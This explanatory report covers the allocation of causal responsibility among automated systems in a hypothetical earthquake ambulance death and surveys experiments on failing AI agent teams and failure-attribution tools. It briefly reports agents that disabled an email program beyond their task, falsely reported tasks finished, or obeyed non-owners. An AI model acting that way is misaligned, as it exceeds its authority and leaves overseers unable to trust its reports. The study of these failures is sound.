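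Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a different number, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average of the person's degrees of responsibility in all the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

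Suppose the dispatch operator had considered, before the earthquake, what its old travel times might do to such a patient:

| What the operator thought might happen | Probability | Dispatch's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| No other delays, so the patient lives | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the robotaxis also cause a delay | 0.3 | 1 |
| The robotaxis and the grid both cause delays | 0.2 | 1/2 |

The degree of blame is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4. If it had never occurred to the operator that robotaxis might stop, its degree of blame would be 0, because dispatch and grid failures together aren't enough to kill the patient. That would reward operators for not thinking about disasters. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a second calculation based on what the operator should have believed, but the formula can't determine what those beliefs are. It also leaves out intentions and the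 alternatives open to the operator, so it doesn't measure moral blame.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a total among the people who jointly produced it. To apply it to the ambulance case, we add the delays one at a time, in every possible order, and note which delay brings the total to 15 minutes in each order.

| Order | Running total in minutes | Decisive delay |
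|---|---|---|
| Grid, fleet, dispatch | 6, 15, 23 | Fleet |
| Grid, dispatch, fleet | 6, 14, 23 | Fleet |
| Fleet, grid, dispatch | 9, 15, 23 | Grid |
| Fleet, dispatch, grid | 9, 17, 23 | Dispatch |
| Dispatch, grid, fleet | 8, 14, 23 | Fleet |
| Dispatch, fleet, grid | 8, 17, 23 | Fleet |

The fleet is decisive in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The grid and dispatch each get 1/6. For n systems, the share of system i is the sum, over every group J that leaves i out, of

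|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! × [v(J with i) − v(J)].

Here |J| is the number of systems in the group J, and v is 1 if the group's delays are enough to kill the patient and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of J come before i in a random order.

Shapley shares have three properties that a court might like. They add up to the whole, systems that contribute equally get equal shares, and a system that never makes a difference gets nothing. But the shares only rank systems within one case. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that Chockler and Halpern designed their degree to be comparable across cases, which Shapley shares are not. If ten systems had to fail together to cause a death, each would have a degree of 1 but a share of 1/10.

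### One more fact about the robotaxis

So far we have assumed that the cars would have stopped even if the traffic signals had been lit. Suppose instead that they stopped only because the signals were dark, as Waymo says many of its cars did in San Francisco. The delays are still 6, 9 and 8 minutes, and the ambulance arrives at the same time. The model needs one more equation, F = G, because the fleet now causes a delay only if the grid does.

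Without the power cut, the grid's and the fleet's delays disappear, so the ambulance is only 8 minutes late and the patient lives. The grid therefore now passes the but-for test. The fleet still passes, because the delay would have been 14 minutes if the cars had kept moving despite the dark signals. Dispatch still fails, because without its delay the other two still add up to 15 minutes.

| Test | Independent delays: grid, fleet, dispatch | Cars stop because of dark signals: grid, fleet, dispatch |
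|---|---|---|
| But-for | No, yes, no | Yes, yes, no |
| NESS | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, arguably yes |
| Degree (2001 definition) | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 |
| Degree (2005 and 2015 definitions) | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shapley | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The tests give different results for dispatch because its delay could be decisive only if the cars stopped and the power stayed on. That combination would never occur by itself in the new model, so the result depends on whether a test allows us to assume it anyway.

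The 2001 definition counts dispatch's delay as a cause. We can set G to 0 and hold F at 1, and the patient then dies with the delay (17 minutes) and lives without it (9 minutes). The 2005 definition doesn't count it, because the patient must still die if we make only some of the changes. If we set G to 0 and leave the fleet alone, the cars drive on and the patient lives. The 2015 definition rules it out more directly, since G was actually 1 and can't change unless it is part of the proposed cause. Dispatch can't be part of a joint cause with the grid or the fleet either, because changing either of those alone already saves the patient, which makes dispatch superfluous.

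The Shapley value depends on what the fleet is assumed to contribute when it joins a group. If it contributes its rule of stopping at dark signals, the fleet and dispatch without the grid cause only 8 minutes of delay. A group is then fatal only if it includes both the grid and the fleet, so these two split the total equally. If the fleet contributes the act of stopping, whatever the signals show, the shares return to 2/3 for the fleet and 1/6 each for the grid and dispatch.

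Under the NESS test, the fleet and dispatch are still a sufficient set, because their combined 17 minutes are enough whatever the grid does. The fleet's 9 minutes alone are not enough, so dispatch is a necessary part of that set and passes Beckers's version of the test. It also passes the stricter test he proposes, which adds that a cause must make a difference to how the outcome came about. Someone could object that the cars' stop was not a separate condition, because the power cut produced it. In that case, the power cut alone accounts for 15 minutes, and dispatch is not necessary to any sufficient set.

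There is a fairly strong case here for assigning dispatch no responsibility. When the delays were independent, the grid and dispatch operators could both argue that the patient would have died anyway, and accepting that argument from both would have ignored 14 minutes of delay. Now only the dispatch operator can make it. But dispatch still added 8 minutes, and the patient's family might reasonably find it odd that those minutes stop counting because of something in a robotaxi company's software.

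Each operator would have a reason to argue for the model that gives it a smaller share. The grid operator's share triples if the cars stopped because of the signals, while the fleet's falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The cars' logs might show why they stopped, if the company releases them.

### Responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley approach to systems whose actions have uncertain results. It assigns responsibility to strategies, which are rules for how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. This is consistent with treating the fleet's rule as its contribution.

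In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash if neither stops. If the first car brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop. The second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. To find what each choice added, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group under consideration does its best to prevent the crash:

| Cars that refuse to brake | Chance of a crash |
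|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's responsibility is the average amount that its not braking adds to the chance of a crash. It adds 0.48 (0.6 − 0.12) when counted first and 0.8 (1 − 0.2) when counted second, an average of 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 (0.2 − 0.12) when counted first and 0.4 (1 − 0.6) when counted second, an average of 0.24. The two shares total 0.88 rather than 1 because the chance of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both cars had braked.

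The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work, so not braking gave up a better chance of stopping. That is a reasonable measure of responsibility for the choice not to brake, but it would be a poor rule for payment. Suppose the second car's owner had fitted better tyres and cut its chance of failing to stop from 0.6 to 0.2. The car's responsibility for the same crash would double to 0.48. Avoiding this would require a model that also includes the earlier decision about tyres.

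The assumption that everyone outside the group does their best is also demanding, because it means comparing what happened with what perfectly coordinated systems would have achieved. The operators in the ambulance case had no means of coordinating. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

### Choosing the model

Halpern's definition gives answers only relative to a model, which he considers an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may look at the sharp bend and a politician at the drinking age, and both can learn something useful. He thinks people should argue openly about which model fits the world. But who chooses the model matters a great deal to anyone who may have to pay for the harm.

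One choice that can change the verdict is what each party could have done instead. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The first is clearly a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the second is not a cause if the first could only release all 15 units or none. If the first could have released 4, which is harmless alone, the second becomes a cause, because adding its 13 units brings the total to 17. Under the 2015 definition, the second is not a cause in either case, although Halpern says of a similar example that the usual aim in law is to count the smaller polluter as a cause too.

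The results also depend on what is treated as one system. Suppose the fleet's 9 minutes came from nine independent cars that each added one minute. If each car is treated as a separate system, nothing passes the but-for test, because removing one car still leaves 22 minutes. Each car has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The nine cars' Shapley shares add up to only about 0.29, compared with 0.67 for the fleet as a unit, and dispatch now has the largest share, at about 0.45. The company could therefore cut its share by more than half by persuading a court to treat each car separately. When the aim is to decide which company should be held responsible, it makes more sense to treat everything one operator controls as one system.

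Small errors in the facts matter as much. No doctor could say to the minute how long the patient would have survived, yet with independent delays the answer changes at almost every step:

| Delay that kills the patient | Passes the but-for test | Shapley shares: grid, fleet, dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 15 minutes | Fleet | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| 16 or 17 minutes | Fleet and dispatch | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
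| 18 to 23 minutes | All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* suggests handling this kind of uncertainty by calculating the Shapley shares for each possible set of facts, then averaging them according to how likely each set is. If 14, 15 and 16 minutes are equally likely, the averages are 1/6 for the grid, 1/2 for the fleet and 1/3 for dispatch. These shares are less sensitive to a single minute, but they depend on the probabilities a medical expert is willing to give.

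Better definitions are unlikely to remove these choices. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) observes that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions and that testing them against people's intuitions about examples can't produce a consensus. He proposes twelve more and argues that one of them is the best. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

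### Omissions and what counts as normal

The dispatch system caused a delay because it didn't use live travel times. That is an omission, and counting omissions as causes can make too many people causes of the harm. If a doctor forgets to give a patient medicine, any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have given it too. In the ambulance case, the causes could include the city, which didn't fit batteries to its traffic signals, and thousands of residents, who didn't push the robotaxis aside.

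A modeller can leave the other 99 doctors out of the model. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed the more principled answer of adding a theory of what normally happens. In the version he later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined situation counts as evidence of a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other doctors' patients, so only the forgetful doctor is a cause.

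"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what people morally ought to do, or what a rule or convention requires. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, a court could count it as a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would attribute the death to the circumstances of the crash. A judgement about what people owed each other is therefore made before anyone works out the cause. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could make any claim about causes false by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal.

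For the ambulance, this choice affects more than one operator. With independent delays, the grid and dispatch both count as causes because of the same imagined situation, in which neither causes a delay and the robotaxis still stop. If a court decided that no normal dispatch service has live travel times after an earthquake, that situation would no longer be at least as normal as what happened, so dispatch would not be a cause. The grid wouldn't be one either, because its delay matters only if dispatch's is absent. The robotaxi company would then be the only cause.

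### Working out the answer for a whole city

Three systems give eight combinations of delays, and each additional system doubles the number. If the 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout area were separate variables, the number of combinations would have 250 digits. Halpern proved that checking whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking under the 2001 definition is even harder. Mu and Najib show that calculating their shares takes only a moderate amount of memory, but their algorithm goes through every group of systems, so the running time can still grow very quickly.

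These limits are probably manageable. Analysts can estimate Shapley shares from a random sample of orders, and they can group cars that behave alike. Finding out what would have happened in each combination is usually harder. The simulations of the Iberian blackout that Red Eléctrica cites show at most that several power plants were jointly a cause. To divide responsibility among the plants' owners, engineers would need to simulate many more combinations.

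Halpern's definitions also exclude feedback, because no variable may affect itself, even indirectly. In the Iberian grid, for example, high voltage disconnected plants, and the disconnections raised the voltage further. A modeller can often represent such a loop by using a separate variable for the voltage at each moment, but this makes the model much larger.

Engineers may find the degree of responsibility more useful before a disaster than after one because, as Chockler and Halpern point out, it measures how well a system tolerates faults. If one component has a degree of 1 for keeping a service running, its failure alone stops the service. If every component has a degree of 1/3, the service survives any two failures.

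### Why causal shares are not shares of fault

Suppose the robotaxis stopped because people were running into the road, as any careful driver would have, while the dispatch operator had ignored warnings about its travel times for years. If the delays are independent, the Shapley shares are still 2/3 for the fleet and 1/6 for dispatch. A court that divided the damages in these proportions would make the robotaxi company pay most of them, even though it had done nothing wrong.

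The arithmetic is correct. The shares measure how often a delay was decisive, and they depend on the number of minutes and the patient's condition, not on how careful the operators were. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the law often doesn't follow their numbers, citing the principle that a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Courts also have their own rules for harms with several sufficient causes.

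Causal tests can still narrow the list of people who might have to pay. If a system's delay makes no difference in any combination, as with the grid's delay when the fatal delay is 16 minutes, its operator has a good argument for paying nothing, however careless it was. Somebody still has to establish what each of the remaining operators should have done differently, which the lengths of the delays don't show.

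## How do groups of AI agents fail in experiments, and can the cause be traced?

Every test of causation depends on knowing what each system did and what would have happened without it. Both are hard to establish after a disaster because it happens only once. Researchers who study groups of AI agents can run the same task many times and change one thing at a time. Most of their agents run on large language models and do office or software work, so applying the results to ambulances and power grids takes some care.

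### When nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis.

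The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to $1,445. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost.

In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each of eight programmer agents, which couldn't message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

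The models ranked differently on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance the number of views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team of the same agents did on another task.

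Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and record whether any agent tested the complete software, whether any found that it was harming patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only about 4 points more after the researchers controlled for the three behaviours.

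That is good evidence that the missing checks matter, but not proof, because a run that went badly for another reason might also contain fewer checks. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

Telling every programmer agent that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work didn't either, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only partly. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to both name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and write a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, this made teams about as safe as single agents.

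All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, so other companies' models might behave differently. The agents also belonged to one team whose manager could appoint a lead, while the operators in the ambulance case have no such manager.

### When each agent has a different user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share something scarce. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings, when the team's agents could communicate:

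| What the agents share | What the researchers measured | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code to a software release | Value of the code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's calendar, with facts about each patient spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

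Larger teams did worse with the computing budget, partly because many of their agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of the agents in teams of four took some action, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. Results improved at every team size when the researchers added a lead agent to the Claude teams.

The clinic experiment comes closest to an emergency. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and each patient's agent has to get them an appointment before a deadline by moving somebody else's routine visit. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time and the patient's details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the urgent facts by the end in 80% of cases.

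Better instructions raised the success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers told the agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what other callers told them, and to book before ending the call. Separate agents can therefore do well if somebody has worked out the right procedure and can make all of them follow it.

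In the fourth setting, the agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. In at least 94% of completed team runs, that request had been sent on toward the agent that placed the order, but the agent had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. Many agents ordered before reading their messages. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read them fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers simply reran them. San Francisco had a similar problem when it sent Waymo "avoid the area" messages, which do little good if they don't reach the software that steers the cars.

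### When every agent gets the same information

Agents can also fail together because they all respond to the same message in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents repeatedly choose between two identical roads. If a fraction *s* of the drivers took a road, the journey lasted

20 + 80*s* minutes.

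An even split gave everyone a journey of 60 minutes, and a road that everybody took would need 100.

When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers might follow this tip and crowd the recommended road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26, but hardly any switched, even after 100 rounds.

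The result depended on the model. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't all settle on the other road. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

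Another experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), tested agents on outdated information, the dispatch system's weakness in the ambulance case. Sixteen agents each had to finish a job on one of two servers before a deadline. The larger server was down at first and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. In one version, agents running on GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of their deadlines. After the researchers added 69 words explaining that the server could recover, the agents missed 7%.

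Better information caused a different problem in a later test. Nine jobs remained, of which the recovered server could finish six and a smaller server two. With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose the recovered server once they learned that somebody had used it successfully. The smaller server stood idle, so only six jobs got done instead of eight. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average with GPT-6.1 Sol to 7.25 jobs. Giving the whole group the same number lowered it to 5.1.

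Any one agent is hard to fault here, because each was working on its own job and had correct evidence that the larger server worked. The people who designed the shared message and gave every agent the same inputs are more plausibly responsible. A city that broadcasts one detour to every navigation app after an earthquake would be in a similar position.

### Errors that agents accept from each other

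The best-known catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST sorts 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three broad groups: poorly designed roles and instructions, breakdowns in coordination, and inadequate checking of results. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. The results with Mythos Preview on the sepsis task support this conclusion.

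*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is a newer catalogue, which lists 20 kinds of failure among agents that work for different people or organisations. It is based on more than 2,500 runs in settings such as legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. Each agent had its own documents and tools, which the others couldn't see.

In all these runs, the researchers found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source. If one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying. In one legal task, an agent reported that nobody had provided two documents, although other agents it had never contacted held both. Somebody reading only that report couldn't tell whether it was a mistake or a lie. To find out, they would need logs of what each agent could see, and those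 logs belong to different organisations.

An agent's own account of its actions can also be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One agent was supposed to delete a confidential email but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures and described eleven selected cases, the study shows that these failures happen but not how often.

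### Traffic signals, dispatch and power grids

Experiments on how physical controllers interact after a sudden change are few. Those that exist are mostly simulations of one kind of controller.

Traffic signals have received the most attention. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) describes tests of signals that learn their timing. The tests used a grid of 25 junctions and a model of Monaco's streets. Signals trained for average traffic did much worse when demand was unusual, such as when heavy west-to-east traffic blocked the middle junction. Further training on the worst patterns improved results for nearly all of those patterns. Sayin and Ahmed (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, used the same approach for nine junctions in central Athens.

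This approach prepares signals only for the kinds of change included in the simulations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that signals trained by reinforcement learning at a single junction cut delays by 11% to 31% compared with well-tuned conventional ones. A version trained on one traffic pattern did less well when traffic was very different from that pattern. The researchers left sensor failures and groups of junctions to future work, although an earthquake would probably cause sensor failures and affect several junctions at once.

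Other emergency systems have had less testing. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) found that agents controlling batteries on a small power network coped well when some of them failed. But that network branches like a tree, and the researchers expect coordination to be much harder on networks with many alternative paths, such as national transmission grids. *DispatchMAS* (2025) simulates emergency dispatch as a conversation between one AI caller and one AI dispatcher, so ambulances never compete for a road. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025) simulated a rescue in which a simple fixed rule saved 34 victims and the best language model saved 28.5 on average, but the models it tested are now old.

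None of these experiments puts a grid, a robotaxi fleet and a dispatch service, each run by a different operator, into the same emergency. San Francisco and the Iberian blackout remain better evidence of how such systems interact, even though nobody can rerun them.

The office and software experiments are most useful for understanding failures that depend on how people have arranged the systems. Controllers that follow the same rule and receive the same outdated information will tend to crowd onto the same road, even if they don't use language. Any fleet can also have an unread message or a task assigned to no one.

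Diffusion of responsibility is harder to apply to machines such as relays. A programmer agent could have tested the complete software but usually didn't, whereas a relay on the Spanish grid could not take into account the voltage at other plants. The idea applies better to the engineers and managers who set the relays, since each might assume that someone else was checking the whole grid.

The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to real disasters at all. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately chose conflicting goals, and the gap varied from almost nothing to 59 points depending on the model. Their agents also had time to test and correct their work, while the Iberian plants tripped within seconds.

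### Finding the agent and the step

Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether software can find where a group of agents went wrong by reading a transcript. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 groups of agents, according to *FALAT* (2026), and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately made the group fail.

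Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods in the original tests found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Finding the step is harder because one agent may act many times. When Du and Chen repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, the best scores were 51.1% for the agent and 33.7% for the step.

Specialised methods have since improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that follows how an error spreads from one step to the next. In October 2026 it had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both halves of Who&When, but finding the step was still much harder than finding the agent. *DeFA* (2026) also counts answers within one or three steps of the right one. That is sensible for repairs, since an engineer can read the surrounding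 steps, but a court would want to know exactly whose action caused the failure.

A successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026), so they know what caused each failure without relying on anyone's opinion. *BLADE* (2026) uses this benchmark in its tests but withholds the correct answer to the task, which is more realistic because engineers facing a new failure rarely have one.

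But making failures this way guarantees that each has a single cause that passes the but-for test, and real disasters often don't have one. In the ambulance case with independent delays, only the robotaxis' delay passes that test, so such a benchmark would attribute the failure to the fleet and leave out the other 14 minutes of delay.

Who&When also labels only one agent as responsible for each failure. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of its runs, an agent whose role included checking or directing the work stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labeled responsible.

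### How Audita works

Du and Chen designed Audita to grade several causes at once, using records that nobody can secretly change. It is meant for groups of AI-controlled machines, such as warehouse robots, and works in six steps.

1. Every agent signs each message with its own cryptographic key, so others can verify who sent it. The message lists the earlier messages it responds to and states the effect it should have.

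2. A recorder stores the messages. At regular intervals it calculates a short code from the latest messages and the previous code, and gives it to every party. If someone later changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the code.

3. After an accident, the operator defines the harm as something the record can confirm, for example that a robot came closer to a worker than the safety limit. Audita then follows the references between messages backwards from that event.

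4. A "production gate" removes commands whose effects never arrived. If two robots received the same dangerous command but one was locked at the time, the command to the locked robot drops out.

5. Audita grades the remaining commands with Halpern's 2015 definition of causation and the degree of responsibility. It also grades omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, if somebody had registered a duty to act.

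6. Audita replays the events without each proposed cause. It reports the cause only if the harm then becomes less likely by a set margin.

Audita also compares each agent's actions with its registered duties. It can therefore identify an agent that broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or one that contributed to the harm without breaking any rule. Du and Chen offer these findings as evidence for courts and insurers, and don't claim to settle who should pay.

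### What the tests of Audita showed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with faults they inserted. They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. The scores below measure the error in the degrees of responsibility that each method assigned, so lower is better.

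| Method | Mathematics team | CulpaBench, average of five types of incident |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the record and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

Du and Chen wrote the CulpaBench incidents and calculated the correct answers with the same kind of causal test that Audita uses, so Audita's perfect score mainly confirms that the software calculates what they intended. The Shapley value was bound to lose some points because it measures something different.

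The tests for false accusations are more informative. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita blamed no one, while language models blamed somebody every time, even when the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

Du and Chen also tampered with the record. Forged messages framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts with ordinary unsigned logs, but had no effect when messages were signed. Deleting messages made the result less certain, and Audita then reported a range of possible degrees and named the sender of each missing message.

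Someone with a valid key can do subtler damage by arranging events so that an innocent agent's action actually causes harm. Separating causal responsibility from fault helps here because the innocent agent can be identified as a cause without being blamed. In 600 such incidents, Audita classified the innocent agent as a cause every time but never as culpable, and it identified the attacker.

When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. Whoever writes the list of duties therefore strongly influences who gets the blame.

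Audita was no better than other methods on Who&When, where it found the right agent 40.8% of the time, because nobody can replay those runs. Its calculation took 62 seconds with 14 possible causes, and the time roughly doubled with each one added, so 30 possible causes would take about 47 days. An investigator using Audita on the San Francisco blackout would therefore have to treat the 829 Waymo cars as a few groups.

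### Could rival companies use it in a disaster?

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, the most important being that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. This may be nearly true within one warehouse, but in the ambulance case hardly any of the influence passes through messages. The robotaxis delay the ambulance by blocking its way, and the grid controller affects traffic by making the signals go dark. The Iberian power plants affected each other through the voltage on the lines.

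Du and Chen measured what happens when this assumption fails. When they moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, Audita could no longer detect 0.157 of the responsibility. It missed those causes but didn't wrongly assign the responsibility to anyone else. If nearly all the influence is physical, though, Audita may explain very little of what happened, even if it blames no one falsely.

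Sensors could fill part of the gap. Traffic signals could record when they lost power, and cars could record why they stopped. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular car stopped because of a dark signal or because of the car in front. In Audita, the agent states which message it was responding to, but a camera image doesn't show what a car was responding to. The companies could therefore still argue about the causal model.

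The next assumption is that the events can be replayed exactly, which requires the same software, the same random numbers and a simulated environment that behaves identically each time. Nobody can replay a city with its drivers, firefighters and remote assistants in this way. Audita can instead simulate the events many times and estimate probabilities, but those estimates are only as good as the simulation.

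The remaining assumption, that nobody steals a signing key, seems easier to meet, since companies already protect keys for other purposes. In a disaster, a car can also lose its mobile connection and be unable to send messages to a shared recorder, so the record may have gaps during the minutes that matter most.

Rival companies would also have to agree to keep a common record. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations accept common rules, and open settings with no central authority. Audita suits the first and could work in the second. A port, for example, could admit only vehicles that sign their messages, whichever company owns them. In a city, however, the grid, the robotaxis and the dispatch service may each answer to a different public authority.

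Companies would probably resist sharing their messages, since Waymo at first cited trade secrets when asked how many cars had stalled. As a compromise, they could exchange only the short codes and give the messages to an investigator after an accident. Competitors would learn nothing useful from the codes, but the investigator could still use them to check whether anybody had altered the record.

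Even with a complete record, Audita would give the patient's family only part of an answer. It would calculate a degree of responsibility for each of the three systems, but all three followed their specifications. If those specifications were the registered duties, Audita would find nobody culpable, because it never assigns culpability to an agent that has kept to its duties. It would also not identify that nobody had the job of keeping the total delay below 15 minutes, unless somebody had registered that duty before the earthquake.

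### Who authorised the agent?

Causal attribution means finding the agent that caused the harm. Principal attribution means finding its principal, the person or organisation the agent acted for. Anyone seeking compensation needs both, because a machine can't pay it.

The two can differ. Suppose a hospital's agent asks a supplier's agent to order medicine for no more than $5,000. The supplier's agent passes the order to a courier's agent but leaves out the limit, and the courier's agent spends $9,000. The courier's agent made the purchase, but the hospital never authorised that price, and the courier could not have known about the limit.

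Shekkizhar and colleagues observed that agents delegating a task sometimes dropped or changed limits such as price ceilings, and that final records no longer showed whose instructions had led to an action. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and the researchers found weaknesses that let one person pose as another. A cryptographic signature on a message shows which agent sent it, but not whether the person instructing that agent had the right to do so.

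The principal is usually easier to find for physical systems than for software agents, because a robotaxi has a registered operator and a relay has an owner. But the operator or owner may not have made the decision that led to the failure. The owner of a badly set relay may have left the manufacturer's settings unchanged or followed a limit that the grid rules allowed, so an investigator still needs to find out who chose the setting and why.

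## Who was at fault if nobody had met these conditions before, and how can it be proved?

Once the patient's family knows who operated each system, it has someone to sue, but in most cases it must prove negligence, the legal term for carelessness. It has to show that an operator owed the patient a duty of care, that the operator breached this duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused the death, and that the death was a foreseeable kind of result. Each operator in the ambulance case would probably answer that nobody had seen these three systems operate together in an earthquake, so even a careful company could not have prevented the death.

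### How much care is enough?

American judges often explain breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947. As Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes it, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

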